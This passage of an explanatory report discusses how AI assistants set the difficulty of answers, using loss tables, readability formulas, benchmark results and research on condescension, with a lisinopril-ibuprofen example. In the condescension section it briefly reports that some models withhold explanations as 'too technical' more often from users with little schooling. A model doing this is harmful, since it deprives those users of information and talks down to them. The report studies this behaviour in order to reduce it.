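A layered answer is longer, and an expert has to get past the plain part. The boundary between the layers also has to be visible. The professionals who read *Othello* with notes did worse partly because the layout made the notes hard to skip. Listeners can't skim a spoken answer, so a voice assistant would have to stop after the opening layer and offer the rest.

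Another way to avoid guessing is to give users a control for how complex an answer should be, as *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) does. Li and colleagues recommend combining such a control with silent adaptation, partly because only the user knows how much time they have. The assistant still has to choose a level for the first answer, because a new user hasn't set the control yet. After that, the control makes the level easy to correct. It also avoids the main weakness of self-ratings, which is that people are often wrong about how much they know. To press "simpler", a user only has to notice that the answer was hard to follow.

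### Working out the choice

The losses in the table are invented. They run from 0, for an answer that fits perfectly, to 6, for a novice who gets an expert answer and may miss the warning about kidneys. The loss is 3 for an expert who gets a plain answer, mostly from wasted time and missing detail. The last two columns give the expected loss for each wording, using probabilities of 0.20, 0.54 and 0.26 for wording B and 0.72, 0.24 and 0.03 for wording A.

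| Answer | Novice | Intermediate | Expert | Expected loss, wording B | Expected loss, wording A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| Expert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.28 | 4.80 |
| Ask first, if the reply is reliable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Layered | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For example, the middle answer to wording B has an expected loss of 0.20 × 2 + 0.54 × 0 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.66. If the assistant could only write at a single level, it should ask, because a reliable reply from the user would reduce the expected loss by 0.66 and asking adds 0.50. But the layered answer has a loss of 0.40, so a reply could reduce the loss by at most 0.40, and the assistant should answer without asking.

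Wording B is in clinical shorthand, so mirroring would probably give it an expert answer, which is the worst choice in the column. The plain answer is best for wording A because the writer is probably a novice and almost certainly not an expert. The expert answer is better than the layered one only when six times the probability that the user is a novice, plus twice the probability that the user is intermediate, is less than 0.40. Even with novices ruled out, the assistant would have to be more than 80% sure that the user is an expert.

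The choice depends heavily on the losses, and the evidence on them conflicts. A company that set them from Copilot's satisfaction scores would assign a loss close to zero to overestimating a user's skill, which would make the expert answer the best choice for everybody. But a novice can be pleased with an answer that they have misunderstood. Wittwer and colleagues measured learning and found that overestimating and underestimating did similar damage. If each level of mismatch had a loss of 1 in either direction, the middle answer to wording B would have a loss of 0.46, and a layered answer would hardly be worth writing. The losses in the table are higher for overestimating because a misread drug warning can cause physical harm.

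### What would reverse the choice

The next table changes one assumption at a time for wording B. These figures are invented as well.

| Change | Middle | Ask first | Layered | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Layered |
| The reply points to the right level only 80% of the time | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.40 | Layered |
| The user is in a hurry | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Middle |
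| A mismatch does twice the harm | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Ask first |
| The assistant needs to ask the question anyway | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Ask first |
| Every user corrects an answer that doesn't fit | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Middle |
| Half of them do | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Layered |

Whether asking is worthwhile depends heavily on how reliable the reply is. If the reply points to the right level 80% of the time and to each wrong level 10% of the time, the assistant's expected loss after hearing it is still 0.43, plus the 0.50 for asking. That is worse than giving the middle answer straight away. To beat the middle answer, the reply would have to be right more than about 92% of the time, which is hard to achieve with one friendly question.

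The third row adds 0.30 to the loss for asking and for giving a layered answer, since both take time that a rushed user doesn't have. A hospital pharmacist with a patient at the counter is better off with a single short answer, even if it is slightly too simple. The fourth row doubles only half of the layered answer's loss, on the assumption that this half comes from readers misunderstanding the answer and the other half from its length. Asking is easier to justify when mistakes do more harm, provided the reply is reliable.

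If the assistant has to ask a question for medical reasons anyway, also using it to test skill adds little burden, so the fifth row lists its cost as 0.20. The question about kidneys and water tablets for the writer of A is an example. The assistant can give the plain answer, name the people at risk, and end with the question, so the user has the warning even if they never reply.

The last two rows assume that a correction carries a penalty of 0.60 for the user and fixes the mismatch completely. If everyone wrote back, the middle answer would be best, in line with what Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found when the penalty for correcting was small. If only half of them do, the layered answer is best again. Wittwer and colleagues give some reason to expect the second case. Their laypeople could ask as many questions as they liked, but the extra questions did not make up for being misjudged. On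 an 18-point scale, scores rose by 6.23 points when the expert had overestimated the layperson, 6.37 when the expert had underestimated them, and 8.47 when the expert had judged them correctly.

### Revising the level during the conversation

An assistant may need to change the level of its answers after the first one. Some of Park and colleagues' participants changed their ratings of their own expertise within a single session, raising them as they got used to a topic and lowering them when they met an unfamiliar concept. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how much users like an assistant's personalised answers, scores an assistant well on knowledge adaptation if it quickly corrects itself when a user indicates a different level.

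Follow-up questions are the most useful signal, and a request for clarification, such as "What does that mean?", is strong evidence that an answer was too hard. In Wittwer and colleagues' experiment, laypeople whose knowledge the expert had overestimated asked an average of 2.40 questions about words or statements they hadn't understood, compared with 0.67 for those the expert had judged correctly. A request for new information, such as "What about other painkillers?", is only weak evidence that an answer was too easy. Underestimated laypeople asked an average of 2.00 such questions, compared with 1.40 for overestimated ones and 0.73 for correctly judged ones, but the difference between the underestimated group and the other two combined was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

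These findings and the losses above suggest some rules for an assistant:

1. Lower the level as soon as the user asks what a basic term means. If the writer of B asks "What's an NSAID?", the estimates become 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01, and the plain answer, with an expected loss of 0.34, overtakes the layered one. The assistant should also repeat in plain words any advice that relied on the term, because the user probably missed that too.
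2. Raise the level more slowly, and only when the user applies an idea correctly. Repeating a word from the assistant's last answer doesn't count.
3. Take requests about form literally. "Shorter, please" may come from a novice in a hurry, so it is a reason to cut words but not to add technical terms.
4. Don't treat silence as understanding. A user who replies "ok thanks" may have misread the answer, so advice that carries a risk should be clear without a follow-up question.
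5. Keep a separate estimate for each subject. A pharmacist who moves on to a question about tax should start again as an unknown user.
6. Adjust the explanation of the particular idea that caused trouble before changing the whole answer. A kidney patient who asks what an NSAID is may need help with types of painkiller and none at all with eGFR.

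## Writing the same answer at different levels of difficulty

After an assistant chooses a level of difficulty, its developer needs a way to check whether the answer is written at that level. The usual measure is a readability formula. These formulas are easy to run and need no human readers, but they use only surface features of the text, so they miss much of what makes an answer hard to understand.

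### What the formulas measure

The most widely used is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid score is a US school grade, so a score of 8 means a typical pupil of 13 or 14 should be able to follow the text. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) trace its history in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*. Rudolf Flesch published the first version in his doctoral dissertation in 1943. He fitted it to a school reading test with 376 passages to predict the grade of children who could answer at least 75% of the questions on a passage. In 1948 he revised it to use sentence length and syllables. Kincaid and colleagues adjusted the weights for the US Navy in 1975, after testing 531 of its personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. Microsoft Word now calculates the score for any document.

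Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published their formula in 1948 to grade school texts. It uses the familiarity of words instead of their length:

score = 0.1579 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.0496 × (words ÷ sentences) + 3.6365

A word counts as unfamiliar if it is not on a list of about 3,000 words that most American fourth-graders know. The final constant applies only when more than 5% of the words are unfamiliar. A score from 7.0 to 7.9 corresponds to grades 9 and 10, and a score of 9 or more to college.

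Here are two passages of fifteen words each:

- Plain: "Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm your kidneys. Ask your doctor for a blood test."
- Technical: "One pill opens the efferent end. The other narrows the afferent end. Renal flow drops."

The technical passage explains why the drugs interact. Lisinopril widens the vessel carrying blood out of each kidney filter (the efferent end), while ibuprofen narrows the one carrying blood in (the afferent end). Few people without medical training could work that out from the passage.

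For the plain passage, the Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 7.5 + 11.8 × 1.6 − 15.59 = 6.2.

| | Plain | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2 | 3 |
| Syllables | 24 | 23 |
| Unfamiliar words | 3 | 3 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Dale-Chall score | 7.2 | 7.0 |

Both formulas rate the technical passage as slightly easier. "Efferent" has fewer syllables than "ibuprofen", and the Dale-Chall formula counts it as one unfamiliar word, the same as "kidneys". The writer of A knows the word "ibuprofen" and has probably never seen "efferent", but neither formula accounts for what the reader knows.

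Readability formulas can also give misleading scores for longer texts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) quotes a medical abstract about measuring glycochenodeoxycholic acid in patients with jaundice. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 10, partly because it has many short abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE". A passage written for children, about generating electricity with artificial leaves that jiggle in the wind, gets a grade of 16.5. It has long sentences and long words such as "electricity" and "harvesting".

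### How the scores compare with readers' judgements

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested the Flesch-Kincaid formula by deliberately damaging texts. They took news sentences that five computer programs had simplified and inserted a full stop at a random point in each one. For one of the best programs, this lowered the average grade level from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", it fell to 0.2. Damaging only one sentence in ten was enough to give that program the best Flesch-Kincaid score of all. The researchers did not test the texts on readers, but random full stops would not make a text easier to read. A developer who rewarded a model for low scores could end up with chopped sentences and no gain in clarity.

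Cachola and colleagues tested how well eight readability formulas and five language models predicted readers' average ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the others. Readers had rated them from 1 (very hard to read) to 5 (very easy).

| Method | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
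| Coleman-Liau index (letters per word and sentence length) | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall score | 0.37 |
| Weakest language model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.45 |
| Best language model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.16 means that the formula accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ratings, while the best model accounts for about 31%. The researchers had told the models to judge how much background knowledge a text required and to ignore readability formulas. Readers rated one expert's summary, about a breath test for a lung condition, 4.05, and the models rated it 4 or 4.5, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9. The summary used the long name "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but immediately explained that this was a serious lung disease. The long name raises the grade, and the formula does not take the explanation into account.

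The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Cachola and colleagues ranked ten collections of scientific summaries by how easy they were to read. Flesch-Kincaid ranked abstracts of computer science papers second easiest, behind only a collection written for children, while the best language model ranked them hardest. They recommend dropping Flesch-Kincaid for this purpose and combining Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau with a language model's rating. Their evidence comes from only 60 English summaries, all on scientific topics, and with a correlation of 0.56, the score for any single answer could still be well off.

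### Texts that leave gaps

Even if a writer could measure difficulty perfectly, the easiest text would not always be the best choice. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), Danielle McNamara and colleagues gave school pupils versions of science texts that differed in coherence. A coherent text makes explicit how its sentences connect and how each part relates to the main theme. Its writer might define a term, repeat a noun instead of using "it", or add a word such as "therefore".

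Pupils who knew little about the subject learned more from a coherent text. Those who knew a lot did better with the least coherent text on tasks that required deeper understanding, such as drawing inferences, solving problems and sorting key words. On simple recall, all pupils did better with the coherent text, according to Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022). McNamara and colleagues argue that gaps in a text make knowledgeable readers work out the missing connections, which deepens their understanding.

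This resembles the expertise reversal effect but has proved less dependable. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020), McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, gave 511 high school students a reading test on either ecosystems or the campaign for women's right to vote. Half read texts that spelled out the connections between ideas, and half read texts that spelled out fewer of them. Average scores were almost identical, at 46.1% and 45.3% for ecosystems and 33.9% and 34.4% for votes for women. The effect of the wording did not depend on how much students already knew. The researchers suggest that they may have changed parts of the texts that the questions did not test, or that the guidance built into the test made up for the gaps. Earlier research they cite had found that skilled readers with high knowledge can do better with the more explicit text.

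An assistant therefore has little reason to leave out connections on purpose. Doing so might deepen a reader's understanding of a subject they are studying, but a pharmacist checking a drug interaction is not studying. She doesn't need "NSAID" defined, but she may miss that a warning applies to patients on diuretics if she has to infer it.

### What a writer can change

A writer has six main ways to make the same answer easier or harder:

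1. Assumed knowledge. An answer for a novice can assume that the reader knows the names of both drugs and little else. One for an expert can assume the whole interaction and only confirm it.
2. Terms. A writer can avoid a term, define it or use it without explanation. Avoiding it is not always kindest, because a novice who learns that ibuprofen is an "NSAID" can recognise the word on the next packet.
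3. Order. Novices need the action first, since they may stop reading early and the reasons will make more sense once they know what the reasons are for. Experts can start from the category that the problem belongs to.
4. Examples. "Short of fluid" is vague until the writer adds "after a stomach bug".
5. Number of facts. Fewer facts are easier to take in, but a writer can safely cut only those that the reader doesn't need.
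6. Length. This mostly follows from the other five, and it can go either way. Removing facts shortens a text, while adding definitions and examples lengthens it.

Sentence length and word choice also matter, but a writer who changes only those will improve the readability score more than the reader's understanding.

### The ibuprofen answer at three levels

These three versions answer the bare question of whether someone can take ibuprofen with lisinopril. Each contains all six required facts.

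For a novice:

> Check with your doctor or pharmacist before you take ibuprofen with lisinopril. Ibuprofen is one of a group of painkillers called NSAIDs, which can harm your kidneys if you also take lisinopril. In some people, the kidneys suddenly stop working, though they usually recover. The risk is higher if you are elderly, take water tablets, are short of fluid (after a stomach bug, for example) or already have kidney trouble. Ibuprofen can also stop lisinopril from lowering your blood pressure as much as it should. If you take both, you need a blood test now and then to check your kidneys, so ask whether one is due. Naproxen is an NSAID too, so switching to it won't help.

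For an intermediate:

> Your doctor or pharmacist should confirm that ibuprofen is safe for you before you take it. Ibuprofen is an NSAID, and NSAIDs interact with ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril. Both drugs lower the pressure that pushes fluid through the kidney's filters, so together they can reduce kidney function and occasionally cause acute kidney failure. The effect usually reverses. The risk is higher if you are elderly, dehydrated or on a diuretic, or if you already have reduced kidney function. NSAIDs can also weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. If you take both, you'll need regular kidney function tests.

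For an expert:

> This is the usual NSAID and ACE inhibitor interaction. Renal function can worsen, even to acute renal failure, but usually recovers. The risk is higher with age, volume depletion (including from diuretics) or existing renal impairment. Renal function should be monitored periodically, and some loss of antihypertensive effect is expected.

| | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
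| Assumed knowledge | The names of the two drugs | What diuretics and kidney function are | The interaction and how it works |
| Treatment of "NSAID" | Explains it | Uses it to classify ibuprofen | Takes it for granted |
| Opening | What to do | What to do | What kind of problem it is |
| Examples | Stomach bug, naproxen | None | None |
| Facts beyond the six | Naproxen is no safer | Why the drugs interact | None |
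| Words | 118 | 86 | 45 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.2 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Only the intermediate reader's answer explains why the interaction happens. An expert already knows the reason, and a novice would first have to learn how a kidney filters blood. The intermediate reader knows enough to follow the explanation, and it may help them see why dehydration adds to the risk.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula ranks the three versions correctly because the specialist terms here happen to be long, but its scores are still misleading. The names "ibuprofen" and "lisinopril" raise the novice version's score by about 1.8 grades compared with one-syllable names, although they are the two words the reader certainly knows.

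The versions assume that the user has reported no medical facts. Wording B includes a filtration rate that calls for firmer advice, so an answer to it would also need to give that advice. A novice would need the reason put as "your last kidney test was a bit low".

### How well models reach a requested level

When people ask a model for an answer "for a ten-year-old" or "for a specialist", the answers will usually sound different, but they may not be at the right level. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" and asked language models to explain each answer for adults with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education.

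Raters then read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions, without knowing the intended level, and judged which level each one suited. They chose the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Whatever the intended level, they most often judged an explanation to be at high school level. The researchers also compiled their own explanations for 40 of the questions from web searches, and raters matched 79% of those to the intended level.

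The readability scores also overlap between levels. The Flesch reading ease score runs from about 0 to 100, and higher is easier. GPT-4's explanations averaged 53.8 for elementary school, 45.5 for high school and 34.7 for graduate school, each with a standard deviation of about 14. A score of 53.8 is usually considered suitable for pupils of about 16, so even the elementary explanations were far too hard for their intended readers. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen elementary explanation would be easier than a randomly chosen high school one only about 66% of the time. Some of this overlap arises because certain topics are harder to explain. But the explanations from one smaller model, a version of DeepSeek R1, barely differed between levels, averaging 34.4, 34.6 and 31.0. The reading ease score did correlate with the raters' judgements in this study, so formulas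 can detect broad differences between groups of texts.

Joshi and colleagues also asked people at each level of education to judge the explanations. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced something new that the reader could connect with what they already knew. Readers who found an explanation too simple moved up a level, and those who couldn't connect it with anything moved down. GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative than the ones the researchers had found, even though the study used only GPT-4 explanations that raters had matched to the intended level. The match was worst for people with graduate training in physics, who found an explanation written for graduates informative on only 19% of questions.

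The study has two weaknesses as evidence about current assistants. It tested GPT-4, an old model, with only a bare instruction and no examples. It also used schooling to stand in for knowledge, but schooling is a poor guide to domain skill, so an explanation for "graduates" had no single right difficulty.

Writing for young children seems to be especially hard for models. *EDUADAPT* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) presents a set of 47,734 science questions with answers, for grades 1 to 12. A language model wrote about 166,000 question-answer pairs from Wikipedia articles and scored them itself on five criteria, including clarity and fit with the grade. The researchers kept only the pairs that scored at least 8 out of 10 on every criterion. Nine open models then answered the test questions after being told the pupil's grade, and three other models scored the open-ended answers from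 1 to 10. The best model, Mistral Small 24B, averaged 6.22 for grades 1 and 2, 7.09 for grades 3 to 5, 7.70 for grades 6 to 8 and 8.38 for grades 9 to 12. The other eight models also generally scored lower for younger pupils.

For that model at least, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the low scores for the youngest pupils. On multiple-choice questions, which required no writing, it was right 86.2% of the time for grades 1 and 2 and 86.3% for grades 9 to 12. The test may be part of the cause. Three education specialists reviewed 1,000 of the questions and answers and gave those for the youngest grades an average of 7.7, compared with 8.9 for the oldest. A model that wrote a good answer for a six-year-old may therefore have lost points because it differed from a poor reference answer. The scores also combine factual accuracy with fit, and many of the faults Naeem and colleagues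 found by hand were invented facts.

### The complexity slider

Panigrahi and August's *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* studied whether models could give readers a control for choosing the level of an answer. Sixteen people, mostly researchers and students, explored scientific topics that were new to them. Each spent 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 15 with one that had a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility. With the ordinary chatbot, seven people typed out the level they wanted. Ten thought the slider's levels needed to differ more, and one said levels one and two felt much the same, as did levels four and five.

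The researchers then tested that complaint on 98 scientific questions. Each model got an expert's report on the question and rewrote it for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Jargon (the share of words missing from the Dale-Chall list), information (the number of separate facts) and length were supposed to rise at each of the four steps. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each measure rose at all four steps.

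| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

This test is strict because one wrong step out of four counts as failure. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right would pass 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so 46% is well above chance and GPT-5.1's 5% is not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning raised jargon correctly between the two lowest levels on 99% of questions, but between the two highest on only 77%. The models might have done better if the levels had been further apart. When Panigrahi and August used child, teenager, college student, graduate student and expert instead, the same model passed on jargon for 80% of questions.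 Even then, the best result for passing on all three measures was 34%.

### Why length is easier to change than difficulty

In both ELI-Why and the slider study, length tracked the requested level more closely than anything else. GPT-4's explanations in ELI-Why grew from an average of 4.6 sentences for elementary school to 8.5 for graduate school, while average sentence length rose only from 18 to 20 words. The share of words outside the 2,000 most common rose from 43% to 55%.

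One likely reason is that difficulty, unlike length, depends on the reader. A model can lengthen an answer by adding a sentence on any aspect of the subject. To make the answer harder by the right amount, it has to estimate what a postdoctoral researcher knows that a senior PhD student doesn't, and the two may know much the same things. Texts for advanced readers also tend to be longer, so a model may learn from its training data to associate expertise with length.

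Researchers measure jargon as a share of all words, which adds to the gap. Suppose a 200-word answer has 80 unfamiliar words, or 40%. If the next version adds 50 words, 15 of them unfamiliar, it has 95 unfamiliar words out of 250, or 38%. The reader sees more jargon, but the share falls, so the step counts as a failure. Length doesn't have this problem because every added word increases it.

Extra words sometimes make an answer easier. In one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, the version for senior PhD students used the term "meta-reason", while the version for postdoctoral researchers explained the idea in simple language. The second version was longer but had less jargon and less information. Researchers call this elaborative simplification, and the novice version of the ibuprofen answer is a deliberate example. A model that simplifies answers by shortening them will tend to cut the definitions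 and examples that novices need most.

In the slider study, twelve of the sixteen participants wanted answers to get shorter as they got simpler, and thirteen wanted them to contain less information. When someone is exploring a topic out of curiosity, a writer can satisfy this preference by leaving facts out. But a simpler answer about a drug interaction should keep its facts and explain its terms, so it cannot also be the shortest version.

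### Prompts that help

Panigrahi and August compared several ways of asking for different levels: numbered levels or named audiences, one prompt or several, and a description of only the easiest and hardest versions or of all five. They settled on a single prompt that names an audience for every level and asks for all five versions together, which lets the model compare each version with the one before. The results above show that writing the versions together is not enough by itself. The wider set of audiences helped more than any other change they report.

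Examples also help, especially in a long conversation, where the earlier turns pull the next answer towards their own level. In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with Gemini Pro 1.1 playing an English teacher. Before each reply, the model was told to write at one of the six European levels for language learners, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (advanced). The ordinary method, few-shot prompting, shows the model sample conversations that each end in a reply at a known level. Retcon instead uses a second program to measure the level of earlier turns, in both the samples and the current conversation, and inserts a label before every other turn. The model then sees dozens of labelled examples, some from the current conversation.

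The researchers measured the mean squared error, which counts a reply one level off as 1 and a reply two levels off as 4. Its square root gives a typical error in levels.

| Prompt | Mean squared error | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.62 | 1.3 |
| Sample conversations, best result | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| Labels on the current conversation only | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Labels on the current and sample conversations, best result | 0.54 | 0.7 |

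A model that ignored the instruction and always wrote midway between B1 and B2 would have an error of 2.92, so even an instruction without examples helps. Most of the remaining improvement comes from adding examples. The labels add a smaller improvement that the number of examples does not explain. With 100 sample conversations, each ending in one labelled reply, the ordinary method had an error of 0.70, while Retcon had an error of 0.56 with a similar number of labelled turns.

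The same program measured the level of the examples and scored the replies, so the model may partly have learned the quirks of that program's scoring. Kogan and colleagues tested one model on one task, with prewritten earlier turns. The levels also describe only how hard the English is. For a novice in medicine, difficulty also depends on technical terms, such as "efferent" in the otherwise simple sentence "One pill opens the efferent end."

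For domain skill, a developer could apply the same idea by describing what the reader knows instead of naming a school grade. An instruction for a novice might read: "The reader takes lisinopril for blood pressure and has no medical training. Include all six facts below, say what to do first, and explain any medical term in a few everyday words. Do not shorten the answer by dropping explanations." None of these experiments tested such an instruction, but it replaces a vague label such as "high school" with the choices that separate the three ibuprofen answers, and a developer can check the resulting answer point by point.

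## Avoiding condescension

An answer at the right difficulty is still condescending if its wording implies that the reader is less capable than they are. Simple words alone don't imply that. "Ibuprofen can harm your kidneys if you also take lisinopril" is easy to read but wouldn't offend a kidney specialist, because it makes no comment on the reader. "The haemodynamics needn't concern you" uses harder words but would offend almost anyone.

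Five habits make an answer condescending. The examples are invented replies to wording B, whose writer gave her dose and her eGFR.

| Habit | Example | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a definition nobody asked for | "Lisinopril is a blood pressure medicine" | She doesn't know what she takes |
| Praising an ordinary question | "What a smart thing to ask!" | A smart question was a surprise |
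| Doubting what the user reports | "Are you sure it was your eGFR?" | She can't read her own results |
| Announcing a guess about the user's skill | "Since you're not a medical person..." | She ranks below people who are |
| Withholding an explanation as "too technical" | "The reason is rather technical" | She couldn't follow it |

Praise for an easy task can make someone seem less able. In experiments that Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues published in 1979, people read about two pupils who succeeded at an easy task and judged the one the teacher praised to be less able than the one who got a neutral response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) includes a simulated user instructed to dislike replies that open with "Good question." or "Perfect!". The profile reflects what its designers expected of some users and doesn't measure how many real users mind such openings.

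An assistant sometimes needs to check what a user reports. It can ask about the number itself, as in "Is that eGFR from the last few months?", since the answer could change the advice. Asking "Are you sure?" questions the user's competence and gives them nothing useful to reply. Withholding an explanation does the most damage, because it deprives the user of information as well as being demeaning, and some models have done it more often to users with little schooling.

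### Why people talk down

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began developing in the 1970s, describes how speakers adjust to each other. They converge when they adopt a partner's pace, accent or vocabulary, and diverge when they emphasise a difference. Listeners generally like convergence, but only up to a point. In 1988 Nikolas Coupland, Justine Coupland, Giles and Karen Henwood applied the theory to conversations with older people and described over-accommodation, in which a speaker adjusts further than the listener needs or wants. The speaker often adjusts to a stereotype of the listener's group and may mean to be kind.

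Language models seem prone to match their users' wording too closely. *Do language models accommodate their users?* measured how much new vocabulary each reply introduced in a set of everyday dialogues. On this measure, people averaged 0.76 and the models listed for that set averaged between 0.66 and 0.73, so the models reused more of their partner's words. A user who writes simply may therefore get simple words back whether or not she needs them.

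The best-known form of over-accommodation is elderspeak, the slow, high-pitched, simplified speech that younger adults sometimes use with older ones. Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden (1999) tested which of its features help. Older adults listened to different versions of route instructions and traced the route on a map. They did better when the speaker elaborated on the meaning and used fewer subordinate clauses. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch didn't help, and listeners reported more trouble communicating when speakers used them.

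The features that helped were mostly different from the ones that irritated people, so a writer can keep the added explanation and drop the sing-song manner. But Kemper and Harden tested speech and route-finding, so the features they found helpful may not transfer exactly to written medical advice.

Kristine Williams and colleagues (2009) analysed videos of staff caring for 20 nursing home residents with dementia. The probability that a resident resisted care was 0.55 when staff used elderspeak and 0.26 when they talked normally. The study was observational, and staff may use elderspeak more with residents who are already upset, so the gap probably overstates the harm.

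Cydney Dupree and Susan Fiske (2019) found a subtler form of condescension in how speakers present themselves. They compared 74 campaign speeches by white US presidential candidates. Democrats used less language about competence with mostly minority audiences than with mostly white ones, while Republicans showed no significant difference. Dupree and Fiske also ran five experiments with 2,157 white participants in total. In one task, participants chose between words such as "sad" and "melancholy" for a message to a partner whose name suggested that she was Black or white. Liberals, but not conservatives, presented themselves as less competent to Black partners than to white ones.

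The effect was small, and most reliable when the researchers classified people by how they described their own politics rather than by questionnaires about authority and hierarchy. People also often play down their competence to seem warm, so a simpler word may express friendliness as much as a low opinion of the listener. The partners were either hypothetical or falsely presented as real, so the experiments can't show how Black listeners would have taken the messages. Still, the finding suggests that people with good intentions can talk down to others. A developer who trains a model to sound warm should therefore check whether its vocabulary gets simpler for some groups, using paired prompts like the two dialect versions of wording A.

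### Detecting condescension in text

Most automatic detection of condescension builds on *Don't Patronize Me!*, a dataset that Carla Pérez-Almendros and colleagues published in 2020. It contains 10,469 excerpts from news articles about vulnerable groups, which annotators rated from 0 (not patronizing) to 4. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) lists the dataset's seven categories, which include offering a shallow solution, making assumptions about a group, speaking as an authority on how its members should live, and describing hardship as beautiful. In one excerpt, a businessman urges families with something to spare to "adopt poor families".

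Xiang and colleagues trained several classifiers on the dataset, in which about 90% of the excerpts are not patronizing. One network labeled every excerpt "not patronizing", so it was 90% accurate but detected none of the patronizing ones. Their best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, reached an F1 score of 0.528. On the 1,046 test excerpts, it flagged about 92, of which 52 were patronizing, and missed 53 other patronizing ones. The best entry in a 2022 contest on the same dataset scored about 0.65.

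Even a much better classifier would be a poor judge of chat answers, for several reasons:

- News articles talk about poor or displaced people to other readers. An assistant talks to the person concerned.
- The categories mostly describe pity. None covers a needless definition or praise for an ordinary question.
- Whether a definition condescends depends on who reads it. "NSAIDs are a group of painkillers" helps the writer of A and may irritate a pharmacist, but the classifier sees only the sentence.
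- Xiang and colleagues got better results after deleting very common words. Such words usually include "you" and "just", which do much of the damage in a sentence like "You just need to ask your doctor".

*TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) is a closer match. It collected Reddit exchanges in which one person accused another of condescension, and its model detected condescension better when it was also given the surrounding conversation. Arguments between strangers on Reddit still differ from an assistant trying to help a user.

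Another option is to define condescension directly and have a language model look for it in an assistant's replies. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* for two models that take spoken questions. They generated each prompt in 48 voices that varied by gender, accent and emotion, and a judge model labelled the tone of every reply. One label covers over-simplified, patronizing replies, which assume low competence and talk down to the user. Because the words of the question stay the same, a patronizing reply to only some of the voices would suggest that the voice caused it.

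### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, instructs them to "avoid condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language" and to help "without over-explaining or diagnosing". For voice assistants, it adds that the tone of voice should fit the conversation, which would rule out elderspeak. The wording was the same in April and October 2025. Another rule forbids unprompted personal comments. In one of its examples, a student asks for help with algebra while a television is on, and the assistant breaks the rule by suggesting that the noise makes it hard to concentrate. Telling a user "You seem new to this" is the same kind of comment.

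Anthropic's published constitution for Claude also lists condescension about users' ability to handle information as a fault to avoid. This wording fits the "too technical" refusal more closely than OpenAI's does.

In OpenAI's example of condescension, a user says that Massachusetts is her favourite state, and the assistant replies that it is technically a commonwealth. The correction is unnecessary because nothing depends on it. If a user asking about lisinopril writes "Paracetamol is an NSAID, right?", the assistant has to correct her, because the answer to her question depends on it. OpenAI's example doesn't show a model how to avoid over-explaining, which is the harder problem when the user's skill is unknown.

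OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that rules about tone are defaults, which the context of a conversation can override. A user who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" changes what counts as over-explaining. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Testing whether models obey

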